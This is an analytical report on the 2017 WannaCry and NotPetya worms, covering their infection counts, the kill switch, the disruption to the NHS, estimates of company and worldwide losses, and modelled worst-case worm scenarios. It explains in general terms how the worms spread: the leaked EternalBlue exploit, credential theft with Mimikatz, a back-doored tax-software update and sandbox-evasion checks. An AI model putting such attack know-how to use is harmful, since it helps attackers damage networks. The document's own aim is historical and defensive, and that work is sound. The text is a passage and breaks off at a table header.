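Stuxnet did little harm elsewhere because its makers wanted it to break one kind of machine without anyone noticing, and a worm that damaged every computer it reached would have exposed them at once. Their restraint is therefore weak evidence of how much damage a worm could do if its makers had a broader aim. Even these well-funded and careful makers could confine only the payload to its target, and the worm itself spread to more than 155 countries. The payload of NotPetya, which Russia aimed at Ukraine seven years later, damaged almost any Windows computer the worm entered.

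## What did WannaCry cost, and how much did its kill switch prevent?

WannaCry infected roughly 230,000 Windows computers in about seven hours on 12 May 2017, and it probably cost between $1 billion and $4 billion. It stopped because a security researcher registered a web address he had found in its code, without knowing that this would switch the worm off. He probably kept a few million computers from being infected. The figure people usually quote, 14 to 16 million, is higher because it counts attacks, and one computer could be attacked many times.

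### A leaked exploit

WannaCry was ransomware, a program that encrypts a victim's files and demands money to restore them. In 2017 ransomware usually arrived by email and needed somebody to open it. WannaCry could enter a computer without any action by the user, because it exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network.

WannaCry used EternalBlue, an exploit that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had developed and a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had published in April 2017. Microsoft had released a patch on 14 March, so users had two months to install it before the outbreak.

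The ransomware was older than the leak. *WannaCry* (2017), a report by Kryptos Logic, the security company whose employee stopped the worm, mentions a variant from February. The makers therefore needed only about a month to turn their existing program into a worm. The February variant also shared an unusual piece of code with a program linked to the Lazarus group, hackers whom some researchers connect to North Korea. The US government formally blamed North Korea that December.

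### Seven hours on 12 May

The outbreak began on a Friday morning. Cisco Talos, a security research group, dates the first requests for the worm's web address to 07:24 UTC. The Wikipedia article *WannaCry ransomware attack* puts the start at 07:44 and the end at 15:03, just after 4 p.m. in Britain.

If WannaCry started on one machine, it had to double nearly 18 times to reach 230,000 machines, or once every 25 minutes, which is about as fast as Code Red. Halstead and Righetti give a doubling time of about 1.2 hours, which allows only six doublings in the same period. If both that doubling time and the 230,000 total are right, WannaCry must have started on more than 3,000 machines or spread much faster at first than it did later.

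The number of infections is also uncertain. Logging the machines that contacted the worm's web address would have given the best count, but nobody owned the address until the outbreak was nearly over. Kryptos Logic suspects that the widely reported figure of 200,000 came from its own records, which began only when the address went live. In May the company estimated that the worm had disrupted a few hundred thousand systems, but a month later its chief executive told Congress that the true number might be 1 to 2 million (*Prepared Testimony of Salim Neino*, 2017). He inferred this from the pace of later attacks and did not show the calculation. The figure of 230,000 is better supported, but it could be several times too low.

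### How a web address stopped the worm

Each new copy of WannaCry first tried to connect to a single web address, a long string of gibberish ending in ".com". It quit if the connection succeeded, and otherwise installed itself, encrypted files and attacked other computers.

Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher at Kryptos Logic, came home at about 2:30 p.m. and got a sample of the worm from another researcher, according to his account in *How to Accidentally Stop a Global Cyber Attacks* (2017), published under his pen name, MalwareTech. He saw the worm trying to reach an unregistered address, so he registered the address, for £8.50 according to TechCentral, and pointed it at a sinkhole. He did this routinely, having registered several thousand botnet control addresses in the past year.

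Hutchins did not learn until the evening what registering the address had done. A colleague misread the code and told him that the registration had triggered the encryption, while another researcher wrote on Twitter that it had stopped the worm. Hutchins ran the worm on a test machine. Nothing happened while the address was reachable, but when he blocked it, the worm encrypted the machine's files.

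He thinks the makers included the check to hinder people studying the worm. Researchers run suspicious programs in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and some sandboxes answer every web request, even those to unregistered addresses. A program can therefore test for a sandbox by contacting an unregistered address, and quit if it gets an answer. Another malicious program, Necurs, does this with five random addresses, which nobody could register in advance. WannaCry's makers used one fixed address, so registering it made every copy that could reach it behave as if it were in a sandbox.

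The kill switch could not restore files that WannaCry had already encrypted, and it did not work everywhere. Stevens (2017) noticed that the check failed on computers that reach the web through a proxy, an intermediary server common in large organisations, so the worm kept encrypting files on those networks. Some firewall operators and Internet providers may also have exposed their own users by blocking the address, presumably because they thought it was malicious. Attackers repeatedly tried to flood the sinkhole with traffic. If they had knocked it offline, the worm would have become active again everywhere.

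New versions with different addresses appeared within days. Check Point's *WannaCry* (2017) reports that the company registered one of these addresses on 15 May and saw about one connection a second. Kryptos Logic thinks someone with basic skills made these versions by editing the original program, and says they hardly spread. Anyone able to change the address could have removed the check. Mackenzie's *WannaCry Aftershock* reports that the worm was still affecting thousands of computers more than two years after the outbreak.

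### Small profits and faulty code

WannaCry demanded $300 per computer. Even if all 230,000 victims had paid, its makers would have collected $69 million, far less than the damage they caused. Very few paid, according to Halstead and Righetti.

One reason was a bug that made WannaCry use only about three Bitcoin addresses for all its victims. Ransomware normally gives each victim a separate address so that the criminals can see who has paid. Hutchins told the podcast host Rhysider that the bug made WannaCry "essentially a file shredder", and that analysts warned the press almost immediately that paying would not bring files back.

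The exploit was also unreliable. When Kryptos Logic tested the worm on its own machines, the worm infected Windows 7 only after several attempts. It failed to infect the older Windows XP and sometimes crashed it. The worm stopped trying an address after five attempts.

Hutchins believes that WannaCry may have been a work in progress that escaped before its makers intended to release it. The payment bug and the badly designed check fit this theory. Halstead and Righetti mention it as a possible explanation for the kill switch, but suggest that the makers may instead have wanted some control over the spread. The second explanation is less convincing because the makers left the address unregistered, so anyone could take it. The makers could also have rushed the release, faults included, because more users were installing the patch every week. Nobody outside the group knows which explanation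 is right.

### The National Health Service

The best-documented victim is the National Health Service (NHS) in England. Organisations called trusts run its hospitals, ambulances and mental health services. The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) found that WannaCry had disrupted at least 80 of the 236 trusts. The worm locked devices at 34 of them, including 25 acute trusts, which run general hospitals. The other 46 reported no infection, but many had shut down email and other systems as a precaution, and some lost access to records they shared with an infected trust. WannaCry also infected 595 GP (family doctor) practices and eight other organisations.

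Staff who could not open patient records or send test results went back to pen and paper. The worm infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, about 1 percent of the total, and hospitals disconnected other devices to protect them. Five acute trusts, in London, Essex, Hertfordshire, Hampshire and Cumbria, diverted ambulances to other hospitals. Two hospitals were still turning patients away the following Tuesday. Nobody recorded how many ambulances or patients had to travel further.

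NHS England, which led the response, counted 6,912 cancelled appointments. That figure left out follow-up visits, so NHS England used the normal ratio of follow-up to first appointments to estimate a total of 19,494. At least 139 of the cancellations were urgent referrals for possible cancer. There is no count of cancelled GP appointments.

The trusts could have prevented most of this. Most infected devices ran Windows 7, for which Microsoft's patch was available. Windows XP, which no longer received patches, ran on only about 5 percent of NHS computers and equipment. NHS Digital, the health service's IT body, had sent alerts about the patch on 17 March and 28 April, but it could not force trusts to act. It had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

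The timing helped. Most GP practices close at weekends, and by Sunday evening 44 percent of them had installed the patch.

### Two estimates of the cost to the NHS

Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues (2019) used hospital records from April to June 2017 in *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS*. They measured how activity at infected trusts changed in the week of the attack, then subtracted the change at trusts that WannaCry had not infected. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes the effects of lasting differences between hospitals and of anything that affected all of them equally that week.

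Infected trusts admitted about 6 percent fewer patients than expected, with planned admissions down 9 percent and emergency admissions down 4 percent. They also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. For comparison, hospitals across England had cancelled about 164,000 in the week before the attack. Ghafur and colleagues multiplied the lost activity by standard NHS prices, such as £1,970 for an emergency admission, and got £5.9 million (95 percent confidence interval £3.6 million to £8.2 million). If WannaCry had infected every trust equally badly, the figure would have been £35 million.

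The Department of Health and Social Care's *Securing cyber resilience in health and care* (2018) puts the cost to the NHS at £92 million. The department had no systematic data on costs, so it assumed that the attack had disrupted 1 percent of a week's care. It also assumed that each of the 80 trusts needed an IT specialist for five days during the attack. It based the much larger cost of IT work afterwards on each organisation's size and how badly the attack had disrupted it.

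| | Ghafur and colleagues | Department of Health and Social Care |
|---|---|---|
| Care covered | hospitals at infected trusts | the whole NHS, including GP practices |
| Basis | recorded activity | assumptions |
| Lost care | £5.9 million | £19 million |
| IT support during the attack | not included | £0.5 million |
| IT support afterwards | not included | £72 million |
| Total | £5.9 million | £92 million |

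Most of the gap comes from the £72 million for later IT work. This is the least certain number in the table, because the department had only a few anecdotal reports of what individual organisations had spent. One of the largest trusts, Barts Health in London, put its loss at about £4.8 million, including lost income and outside experts. If one trust lost that much, £5.9 million is far too low as a total for the NHS, although it is a good estimate of the hospital care lost.

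### Whether patients died

NHS organisations reported no cases of harm to patients. Ghafur and colleagues found no significant difference in deaths in accident and emergency departments, either across all trusts or between infected and uninfected ones.

This is weak evidence that nobody died because of the attack. The confidence interval for infected trusts runs from 0.1 fewer to 0.1 more deaths per trust per day. The upper end would mean nearly 20 extra deaths over a week at 25 acute trusts. The study did not cover deaths elsewhere in the hospital, or harm from delayed diagnosis. Ghafur and colleagues point out that staff whose computers were down could not have filed the usual reports of safety incidents.

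Another study, *Impact of primary to secondary care data sharing on care quality*, did find a link with deaths. It reports that hospitals affected by WannaCry had a mortality index about 7 points higher in 2017. Such indices usually set the average at 100, so this would mean about 7 percent more deaths over the year. One week of disruption could hardly have caused that many extra deaths, which is more than normally occur in three weeks. The affected hospitals probably differed from the others in some other way.

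### The worldwide cost

Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so they made two of their own.

For the first estimate, they divide NotPetya's estimated damage of about $10 billion by about 664,000 infections and get about $17,000 per infection, though the rounded figures give $15,000. Multiplying $17,000 by WannaCry's 230,000 infections gives about $4 billion. They treat this as an upper limit because NotPetya wiped whole disks, while WannaCry mainly encrypted data files, some of which victims could recover.

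This limit is only as reliable as the two infection counts. The NotPetya count traces back to one anonymous expert's impression of Ukraine. If WannaCry infected 1 million computers before the kill switch, as Kryptos Logic's chief executive thought possible, the same method would give $17 billion. NotPetya's cost per infection also reflects the particular companies it hit, and WannaCry's victims may have had much less to lose.

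The second method scales up the £5.9 million estimate, first from hospitals to the whole NHS and then to the world, which gives about $1 billion. Halstead and Righetti have little confidence in this figure because both steps rely on subjective assumptions.

A simpler calculation shows how much those assumptions matter. The two estimates of the NHS's losses, £5.9 million and £92 million, are between 0.01 and 0.1 percent of the NHS budget in England. If the world economy suffered in proportion, WannaCry cost between $4.4 billion and $68 billion. Even the bottom figure is more than four times the $1 billion that Halstead and Righetti derive from the same hospital data. The NHS was one of the worst-hit known victims, so this calculation probably overstates the total.

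Their range of $1 billion to $4 billion, or $4,000 to $17,000 per infected computer, is reasonable, but it is a judgement based on weak evidence. Their summary uses $1 billion, and one of their later calculations uses $2 billion.

### How much the kill switch prevented

Two weeks after the outbreak, Kryptos Logic claimed that the kill switch had prevented 14 to 16 million "infections and reinfections". The company got this number by counting connections to the sinkhole, after filtering out web browsers and attacks on its servers.

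The number of connections can be much larger than the number of computers. When WannaCry broke into a machine after the registration, the new copy contacted the address once and quit. The machine was still unpatched, so the worm could break in again an hour later and add another connection. Computers that had caught the worm before the registration also contacted the address each time they restarted. Kryptos Logic assumed they restarted one to three times a day.

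The connections came from about 727,000 Internet addresses, many of which represented whole networks. At one organisation, a single infection on 18 May led to almost 150,000 connections a week later. Kryptos Logic guessed that these came from at least 15,000 machines and possibly as many as 150,000. It estimated that the kill switch had protected 2 to 3 million systems worldwide, and called this estimate conservative.

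Hutchins had published a much lower count a week earlier. MalwareTech's *Note on WannaCrypt Infection Count Accuracy* (2017) gives 416,989 connections up to the morning of 19 May, excluding browsers. If both counts measure the same thing, about 97 percent of the connections came in the second week. Kryptos Logic did see a sharp late rise in China, which accounted for 6.26 million of the connections according to SecurityWeek. The two counts may also have used different filters.

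The total kept rising, to 60 million in June and about 900 million by December. By then it was more than twice the roughly 400 million computers running a vulnerable version of Windows, so it could not be a count of machines. Kryptos Logic's year-end report *WannaCry* (2017) states that the figure measures the number of attempts.

Halstead and Righetti nevertheless suggest that infections could have been 50 to 200 times higher without the kill switch, based on the 14 to 16 million figure and Kryptos Logic's guess that tens of millions of computers were at risk. By the company's estimate of 2 to 3 million protected systems, infections would have been only about ten times higher. Estimates of the money saved vary just as widely.

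Even an exact count of the machines the kill switch protected would not show how far WannaCry would have spread without it. The count would be too low because each of those machines would have attacked others. But encrypted files would also have alerted owners to the problem. Kryptos Logic suspects that thousands of organisations left their computers unpatched because the kill switch had hidden the problem from them. If they had noticed the first attack, many of the attacks the company recorded months later would not have happened.

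Limited evidence from the NHS suggests that the kill switch spared relatively few further organisations. WannaCry locked devices at 637 NHS organisations before the kill switch took effect. By mid-September, officials had found only 92 more whose systems had tried to contact the kill switch's web address, and some of those may have been doing security work. These counts don't show how many more computers the worm would have locked inside each organisation. Many trusts had also disconnected or patched their systems by the end of the weekend. Without the kill switch, the worm might still have reached more trusts on Friday evening, since 29 of the 34 infected trusts were in the north, the Midlands and the east of England, which NHS England believes it hit first.

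## Why did NotPetya cost billions, and why did the loss stop there?

NotPetya broke out on 27 June 2017 and wrecked computers at companies around the world, many of which did business in Ukraine. The usual estimate of its cost is $10 billion. Eight large companies reported combined losses of $1.8 billion, and the rest of the total is much less certain. The damage went no further mainly because the worm entered through Ukrainian tax software and then spread only inside the networks it had reached.

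### How it got in and spread

Hackers in the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, carried out the attack. The American and British governments publicly blamed Russia in February 2018, as Meyer reported in *Russia Blamed for ‘Costliest Cyberattack in History’* (2018). The hackers had put a back door into M.E.Doc, an accounting program that almost every company filing taxes in Ukraine had to use. They sent the worm out through an automatic update, so nobody at the victims' offices had to open an attachment.

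NotPetya used two tools to spread inside a network, according to a case study by Columbia University's school of public affairs (SIPA, 2022). One was EternalBlue, the leaked exploit that WannaCry had used six weeks earlier, which worked only on unpatched computers. The other was Mimikatz, which finds administrators' login details in an infected computer's memory. With those details, the worm could also enter patched computers on the same network.

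This is how the worm spread through Maersk, the Danish company that ships about a fifth of the world's containers. Adam Banks, who ran the company's technology, says in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief* that Maersk had patched its computers against EternalBlue but ran M.E.Doc on a server it was about to move to the cloud. The day before the outbreak, an administrator with rights over the whole network logged on to that server to take an inventory. NotPetya stole the administrator's credentials and, within seven minutes, infected 55,000 PCs and 7,000 servers, nearly every machine it could infect.

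Growing from one infected machine to 62,000 takes about 16 doublings, or one doubling every 26 seconds. Code Red took 26 to 37 minutes to double, depending on the estimate. The Maersk numbers are approximate, since Banks also said the company had only 6,200 servers.

NotPetya displayed a ransom demand, but its makers could not have restored a victim's data in return for payment, because they had not designed it to keep track of the decryption codes (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020, *Pirates without Borders*). At first it looked like a new version of Petya, an ordinary ransomware program from 2016. Unlike WannaCry, NotPetya made the whole disk unreadable, including the operating system.

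Banks said in 2025 that Microsoft had broken NotPetya's encryption for Maersk, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. But Microsoft would have had to decrypt each computer separately, which was impractical for tens of thousands of them.

### What companies lost

Crosignani and colleagues collected the losses of eight listed companies from company filings and news reports.

| Company | Loss, $ million | What happened |
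|---|---|---|
| Merck (pharmaceuticals) | 670 | manufacturing, research and sales stopped for a time |
| FedEx (delivery) | 400 | its European business, TNT Express, still had delays six weeks later |
| Maersk (shipping) | 300 | port terminals stopped, and staff did most other work by hand |
| Mondelez (food) | 180 | deliveries failed; investigating and restoring IT cost $84 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | 117 | production, shipping and invoicing stopped at several sites |
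| Nuance (software) | 92 | hospitals lost its dictation and transcription service |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | 43 | some sites had no email for days |
| WPP (advertising) | 15 | separate internal systems limited the damage |

Merck's own reports roughly support the largest figure. Merck reported in its full-year results that it lost about $260 million in sales in 2017, or 0.6 percent of its annual sales, including about $135 million in the third quarter. Its finance chief put other costs of the attack at roughly $175 million in the third quarter and expected about the same in the fourth, according to RAPS, a professional body for drug regulation specialists. The lost sales and other costs add up to about $610 million.

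Merck also borrowed $240 million worth of a cancer-preventing vaccine from a US government stockpile, partly because of the production shutdown and partly because demand had been higher than it planned.

Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* puts NotPetya's effect on profit at $250 million to $300 million, most of it in the third quarter. This was about 1 percent of the group's revenue, but its underlying profit for the year was only $356 million.

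In 2025 Banks gave a much higher number. He said the attack and recovery had cost $700 million, not counting lost revenue, which he had put at $350 million in 2019. Some of the $700 million may have been investment in new systems, which would reduce profit only over several years. The figure Maersk gave its shareholders at the time deserves more weight than one from a conference talk eight years later, but the gap shows how much a reported loss depends on what the company counts.

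Other victims may not have disclosed their losses. Andrew Powell, who later became Maersk's security chief, said that two American companies had suffered more than Maersk. Dark Reading's *Maersk CISO Says NotPeyta Devastated Several Unnamed US firms* took him to mean companies that had never disclosed the damage, but Merck and FedEx also fit his description, and both had published their losses.

### How Maersk recovered

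Maersk's chief executive told investors in August 2017 that its terminals could not move cargo for up to two days and that business was back to normal after two weeks. The Los Angeles Times article that reported this, *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017), adds that the company's Los Angeles terminal was closed from 27 June to 1 July. Banks says it took three months to get all systems running again.

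The hardest part was restoring Active Directory, the Microsoft system that holds the accounts and permissions of everyone on a company's network. NotPetya had destroyed every online copy, but one survived in a West African office because a power cut had disconnected the server. The office was probably in Lagos, Nigeria, according to both Banks, who led the recovery, and Powell, although the best-known account, by the journalist Andy Greenberg, puts it in Ghana. The local administrator took out the hard drive, and Maersk's corporate jet brought it to Copenhagen. Rebuilding Active Directory took nine days.

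Maersk executives disagree about how much the recovery depended on this drive. Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed* reports Powell's view that it was the only reason the company could recover. Banks says that it saved up to four weeks, which would still have been an expensive delay. Banks's version is easier to believe, because the worm had not touched Maersk's Linux computers, mainframes or main data storage. The company therefore still had backups of its data, although the index to them was on an infected server.

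Many accounts say Maersk reinstalled 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days. But Banks's own timeline, in Infosecurity Magazine's *#GartnerSEC*, says the company built only 2,000 laptops between the fourth and ninth days. Reinstalling all the machines probably took longer than ten days, even with the 10,000 extra people Maersk brought in from Deloitte and IBM.

Meanwhile, employees organised shipments over WhatsApp and on paper. Maersk's volume fell by only 20 percent during the rebuilding. Banks says that 95 percent of containers arrived on time, because port authorities let Maersk move goods for four weeks without customs clearance and file the paperwork afterwards.

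### Where the $10 billion came from

The White House never published a calculation for the $10 billion. Halstead and Righetti traced the figure to Tom Bossert, President Trump's homeland security adviser at the time of the attack, who gave it to Greenberg for a 2018 article. Bossert may have seen confidential reports from companies, but nobody outside the government can check his number.

The best support for a loss in the billions is a 2023 study by Crosignani and colleagues in the *Journal of Financial Economics*. The eight companies that NotPetya hit directly lost a total of $1.8 billion. The study estimates that their customers lost another $7.3 billion in profit, which brings the total to $9.1 billion.

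To estimate the customers' losses, the researchers used a commercial database of business relationships to find 233 customers and 320 suppliers of the eight companies. They compared each one with firms of similar size in the same country and industry that had no such link. For example, suppose one American maker of medical equipment ships with Maersk, and another of about the same size ships with a line that NotPetya did not hit. If the first firm's profit falls relative to the second's after June 2017, the difference is an estimate of what the attack cost the first firm. Profits in the two groups had followed similar trends before the attack, which makes the comparison more credible.

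Customers' yearly profit, as a share of their total assets, fell by 1.3 percentage points compared with the other firms. The margin of error is large, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.1 to 2.5 points. The study found no significant loss among suppliers.

The conversion from percentage points to dollars seems to contain a mistake. A fall of 1.3 percentage points in profit relative to assets means a loss equal to 1.3 percent of assets. The customers in the working paper's data had combined assets of about $9.1 trillion, so the loss would be about $118 billion a year. Their combined profit was about $560 billion a year, and 1.3 percent of that is $7.3 billion. The researchers say they used the customers' profit rates, which they would not have needed to calculate a percentage of assets, so they appear to have treated a fall of 1.3 points as a 1.3 percent fall in profit.

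The study is good evidence that customers' profits fell, but not that they lost $118 billion or any other specific amount. The comparison gives every customer equal weight, but the largest quarter owned about 80 percent of the assets. A few weeks without deliveries could ruin the year for a small manufacturer and hardly affect a company with $136 billion in assets.

The estimate also has biases in both directions. It may be too high because it counts as losses sales that were only delayed, as at Beiersdorf, and sales that moved to rivals. If the medical firm that shipped with Maersk lost orders to its competitor, the comparison adds the competitor's gain to the firm's loss.

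On the other hand, the researchers left out all companies in Ukraine and Russia, along with government agencies, hospitals and other organisations without public accounts. They also left out the French building materials company Saint-Gobain and the law firm DLA Piper, because their database lacked the necessary supply-chain records. Halstead and Righetti estimate that including Ukraine, adjusting for its lower incomes, would raise the total to roughly $17 billion. They cannot say how far the opposite bias offsets this increase, and settle on about $10 billion.

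### The estimate from Ukraine

Halstead and Righetti also estimated the damage without relying on the companies' reports. Ukraine's finance minister, Oleksandr Danylyuk, said NotPetya had cost the country 0.5 percent of GDP, or about $560 million in 2023 dollars. Dividing this by 500,000 infections gives about $1,100 for each infected computer in Ukraine. They then scaled the cost up for richer countries. German GDP per person was 17 times Ukraine's, for instance, so they assumed an infection there cost 17 times as much. Their worldwide total was about $2.6 billion.

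That is almost certainly too low. Subtracting Ukraine's share leaves about $2.0 billion for all other countries, but the eight companies alone reported $2.2 billion, also in 2023 dollars. The two figures could be consistent only if much of the business was delayed rather than lost. The minister's figure is doubtful too. In the article that quotes the minister, the head of Ukraine's cyber police calls such calculations "rather arbitrary" and says nobody yet knows exactly what the worm did.

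The number of infections is also uncertain. The worldwide figure of about 670,000 is based on an estimate of 500,000 for Ukraine, which was one anonymous expert's impression. Maersk's experience suggests that the worldwide figure is too low. If three-quarters of infections were in Ukraine, there were about 170,000 everywhere else, and Maersk's 62,000 would be more than a third of those. That share seems too large for one company, since Powell thought the worm had damaged about 600 companies and Maersk's chief executive said 7,000.

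A higher infection count would lower the cost per infection, which Halstead and Righetti put at about $17,000. Maersk's reported loss works out to less than $5,000 per infected machine.

NotPetya therefore cost at least about $2 billion, if most of the losses companies reported were real and not just delays. A total of $10 billion is plausible once losses to customers, Ukraine and smaller victims are included, but no published calculation establishes it.

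### Why the damage stopped

A company could catch NotPetya only if it ran M.E.Doc or had a network connection to an infected computer. Code Red, Slammer and WannaCry attacked addresses all over the Internet, but NotPetya used its exploit only within networks. Maersk had M.E.Doc on a single computer in Ukraine, which was enough to infect its offices worldwide. A similar company with no links to Ukraine was fairly safe, even if it had not kept up with security patches.

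Inside a network, very little stopped the worm. According to Greenberg's book, which Halstead and Righetti cite, NotPetya infected 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank and 70 percent of those at the post office, although staff there tried to shut systems down. At Maersk's Copenhagen site, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked. Maersk ordered its whole network switched off, but this took six to eight hours, and the worm had spread through it in seven minutes. The outbreak at Maersk ended because the worm had infected nearly every computer it could.

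Patching probably helped less than it had against WannaCry. The patch blocked EternalBlue, but NotPetya could still spread by logging in with an administrator's password. Limiting administrators' rights might have helped more. Banks guesses that if Maersk had granted those rights only for specific tasks and short periods, NotPetya would have infected 400 to 500 of its machines instead of 55,000.

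Maersk later installed software that automatically disconnects any device behaving suspiciously. When a related worm called Bad Rabbit infected an employee's computer in Russia, it did not spread to any other machine in the company. Banks acknowledges that the two attacks were not identical, so this only suggests that the software stopped the spread.

The economic damage also did not spread far beyond the infected companies. Profit fell by 2.9 points at customers that had one to four suppliers in the same industry as the supplier NotPetya hit, but it did not fall at customers that had five or more. The losses did not reach the customers' own customers. Firms drew on their cash and bank credit, and Crosignani and colleagues found no significant cuts in jobs or investment.

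They note that this happened during an economic expansion, when banks were willing to lend. The worm also hit only one company in most supply chains. If it had stopped several shipping lines at once, Maersk's customers could not have switched as easily. These findings may therefore not apply to a much larger outbreak.

Backups and rebuilding kept the losses temporary, though Ukraine seems to have fared worse. Dmytro Shymkiv, a senior official in the president's office, said that about 10 percent of the country's computers had failed on the day of the attack and that half of those were beyond repair. His figures are a rough impression, since nobody seems to have counted the computers.

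### What the attackers intended

NotPetya's makers wanted to paralyse Ukrainian banks, companies and government offices. Their choice of M.E.Doc shows this, because hardly anyone outside Ukraine had a reason to use it. They also wanted the damage to be permanent, or they would have kept a way to decrypt the data.

It is less clear whether the hackers meant to hit foreign companies. Crosignani and colleagues say the worm spread beyond its target inadvertently. But the hackers could easily have known that multinational companies also pay taxes in Ukraine, and hurting those companies would have discouraged others from doing business there. They may not have expected one computer in Odessa to bring down a shipping company's offices around the world, and it might not have done so without the administrator's login the day before.

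The harm to Russia is the best evidence that the attackers lacked full control. The Los Angeles Times reported that the worm hit Russia and Ukraine especially hard. The first version of Conficker spared computers with a Ukrainian keyboard layout. If NotPetya had any similar protection for Russian companies, it did not work well. There is no good estimate of what those companies lost.

Stuxnet's makers had restricted its payload to the intended target but had not confined the worm's spread. NotPetya's makers limited where the worm could start and how it could spread, but not what it would destroy. It is unclear whether they kept it from spreading between networks to spare the rest of the world or because they did not need such spread to reach Ukraine.

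## How much damage could a worst-case worm have done?

A worst-case version of WannaCry or NotPetya could plausibly have cost about $100 billion in 2017, ten times the usual estimate for NotPetya but only about 0.1 percent of that year's world output. Estimates for hypothetical worms range from tens of billions of dollars to almost $4 trillion, mainly because nobody knows how many machines such a worm would reach or how the cost per machine would change as more machines were infected.

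### Early forecasts of speed

In 2002, Staniford and colleagues made the first well-known forecast, arguing that a well-prepared attacker could take over most vulnerable machines on the Internet in between a few minutes and an hour. They thought an even faster worm might need only tens of seconds, leaving people no time to respond. They also thought a slower worm that looked like normal traffic could take over more than 10 million computers.

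Some readers doubted the forecast until Slammer infected 90 percent of its vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Bradner (2003) wrote in *Doing better than Andy* that Slammer had shown the forecast to be too conservative, but ten minutes is within the range the researchers gave. Slammer therefore confirmed their forecast of speed, but not of scale, since only about 75,000 machines were known to have been infected.

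Staniford and colleagues also thought an attacker with a million machines could play "a significant role in warfare between nations". Nobody has tested this. Conficker's creators controlled about a million machines in 2009 and used them for spam and fake antivirus software.

### Weaver and Paxson's $50 billion worm

Two of the three researchers, Nicholas Weaver and Vern Paxson, estimated the cost of such an attack in *A Worst-Case Worm* (2004). They imagined a hostile state trying to do as much economic damage to the United States as possible. This state would have experienced programmers, large test networks and months to prepare, according to Bekker (2004) in *Researchers Estimate Worst-Case Worm Damage at $50 Billion*. Its worm would use a zero-day in a common Windows service. It would destroy data and, on some machines, the built-in software a computer needs to start.

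Weaver and Paxson assumed 50 million infected computers. They supported this number with data on the 2003 Blaster worm. Eight million infected machines had contacted Microsoft's update service for the Blaster removal tool, even though users had had almost a month to install the patch before the outbreak. Many more machines would be unprotected against a worm using a zero-day, but the increase from 8 million to 50 million is a judgement.

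Weaver and Paxson's estimate covers lost productivity, repair time, lost data and damaged equipment. It counts damage to home computers as zero, according to Bradner (2004) in *Estimating the cost of a Windows Armageddon*. The total is $52 billion with their lower assumptions and $103 billion with somewhat higher ones, or 0.4 to 0.8 percent of American output at the time. That averages about $1,000 to $2,000 for each of 50 million machines.

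Staniford, originally the paper's third author, withdrew his name because he thought the estimate was too low. Donelan argued on the network operators' mailing list that it was too high, because companies already rebuild Windows computers regularly and budget for it. He also doubted that the attack on start-up software would work on many machines, since that software varies so much between models, and pointed out that repair shops often replace whole boards or computers anyway.

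Donelan's objection is only partly convincing. A company that rebuilds a few computers a week does so while the rest of its network is running. In *Worst case worm damage estimates* (2004), Donelan conceded that repair shops would run out of replacement PCs if 50 million failed in one morning, though he disputed the repair and productivity costs. The slow part of Maersk's recovery in 2017 was restoring the system that held everyone's accounts, which took nine days, whereas another participant in the discussion had considered only the time to reload Windows, which he thought a technician could do in five minutes. Maersk's reported loss was almost $5,000 per infected machine, so $1,000 to $2,000 does not look too high for a large company.

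Donelan's first message also lists mi2g's loss estimates for ten earlier worms and viruses, which total $132 billion. If those figures were right, ordinary email worms would already have cost more than Weaver and Paxson's worst case, in which 50 million computers lose their data. This is further evidence that mi2g's figures were too high.

### The Lloyd's scenarios of 2019

The most detailed published scenarios come from the insurance industry. One is *Bashe attack* (2019) by CyRiM, a Singapore-based research project whose founding members include Lloyd's, the London insurance market. The Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies built the model. In the scenario, criminals release ransomware that arrives by email, encrypts the computers on a company's network and forwards itself to everyone in the victims' address books. The criminals demand $700 per machine.

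The study has three versions of the attack. For the two more severe versions, Halstead and Righetti inferred the number of machines from the number of companies.

| | Least severe | Middle | Most severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's devices running the targeted software | 43% | 97% | 97% |
| Companies infected | 250,000 | 501,000 | 613,000 |
| Machines encrypted | 30 million | about 60 million | about 73 million |
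| Worm also wipes backups | no | no | yes |
| Direct loss, $ billion | 59 | 110 | 133 |
| Indirect loss, $ billion | 26 | 49 | 60 |
| Total loss, $ billion | 85 | 159 | 193 |

Lloyd's mixed up two of these versions in *Global ransomware attack could cost businesses almost $200bn, new study finds*. It paired the $193 billion loss with 30 million devices, but in the study that number of devices belongs to the $85 billion version.

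Most of the direct loss is lost production and sales, which come to $50 billion of the $59 billion in the least severe version. Clean-up accounts for $8 billion and ransoms for about $1 billion. The United States loses the most in all three versions, at $46 billion to $89 billion, because the worm infects many of its largest companies. Europe has more infected small firms, which lose less revenue per day.

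The model seems to give too little weight to backups. Between the middle and the most severe version, the number of infected companies rises by 22 percent and the total loss by 21 percent, so wiping the backups adds almost nothing to the modeled loss per company. That is hard to believe, since Maersk's recovery from NotPetya depended on backups that the worm had not reached.

The assumptions about spread inside companies also look low. In the model, about 15 percent of machines are infected at the median company, and the experts consulted by the modellers put the technical limit at a little over 40 percent. Halstead and Righetti point out that real worms have exceeded that limit. NotPetya infected 90 percent of the computers at one Ukrainian bank, and WannaCry reportedly infected the same share at the Spanish telephone company Telefónica. Raising the assumed infection rates would increase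 the total by less than one might expect, because a company may have to stop work when a tenth of its machines fail, and infecting the rest then adds mostly clean-up costs.

CyRiM calls even the least severe version unlikely. It also says that the $193 billion is not an upper bound.

### Extrapolating from WannaCry

Halstead and Righetti estimate the cost of a worst-case worm in four ways. In one, they suppose that WannaCry had no kill switch and that nobody had installed the patch. They start from 230,000 infections and a loss of $2 billion after seven hours, then assume that infections keep doubling every 1.2 hours and that losses grow in proportion. About 400 million computers ran a version of Windows that WannaCry could attack.

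A worm can't keep doubling at a constant rate, because uninfected machines become scarce towards the end. The last column below corrects for this with the standard S-curve, assuming 400 million vulnerable machines.

| Extra hours of spread | Infections, constant doubling | Loss | Infections, S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
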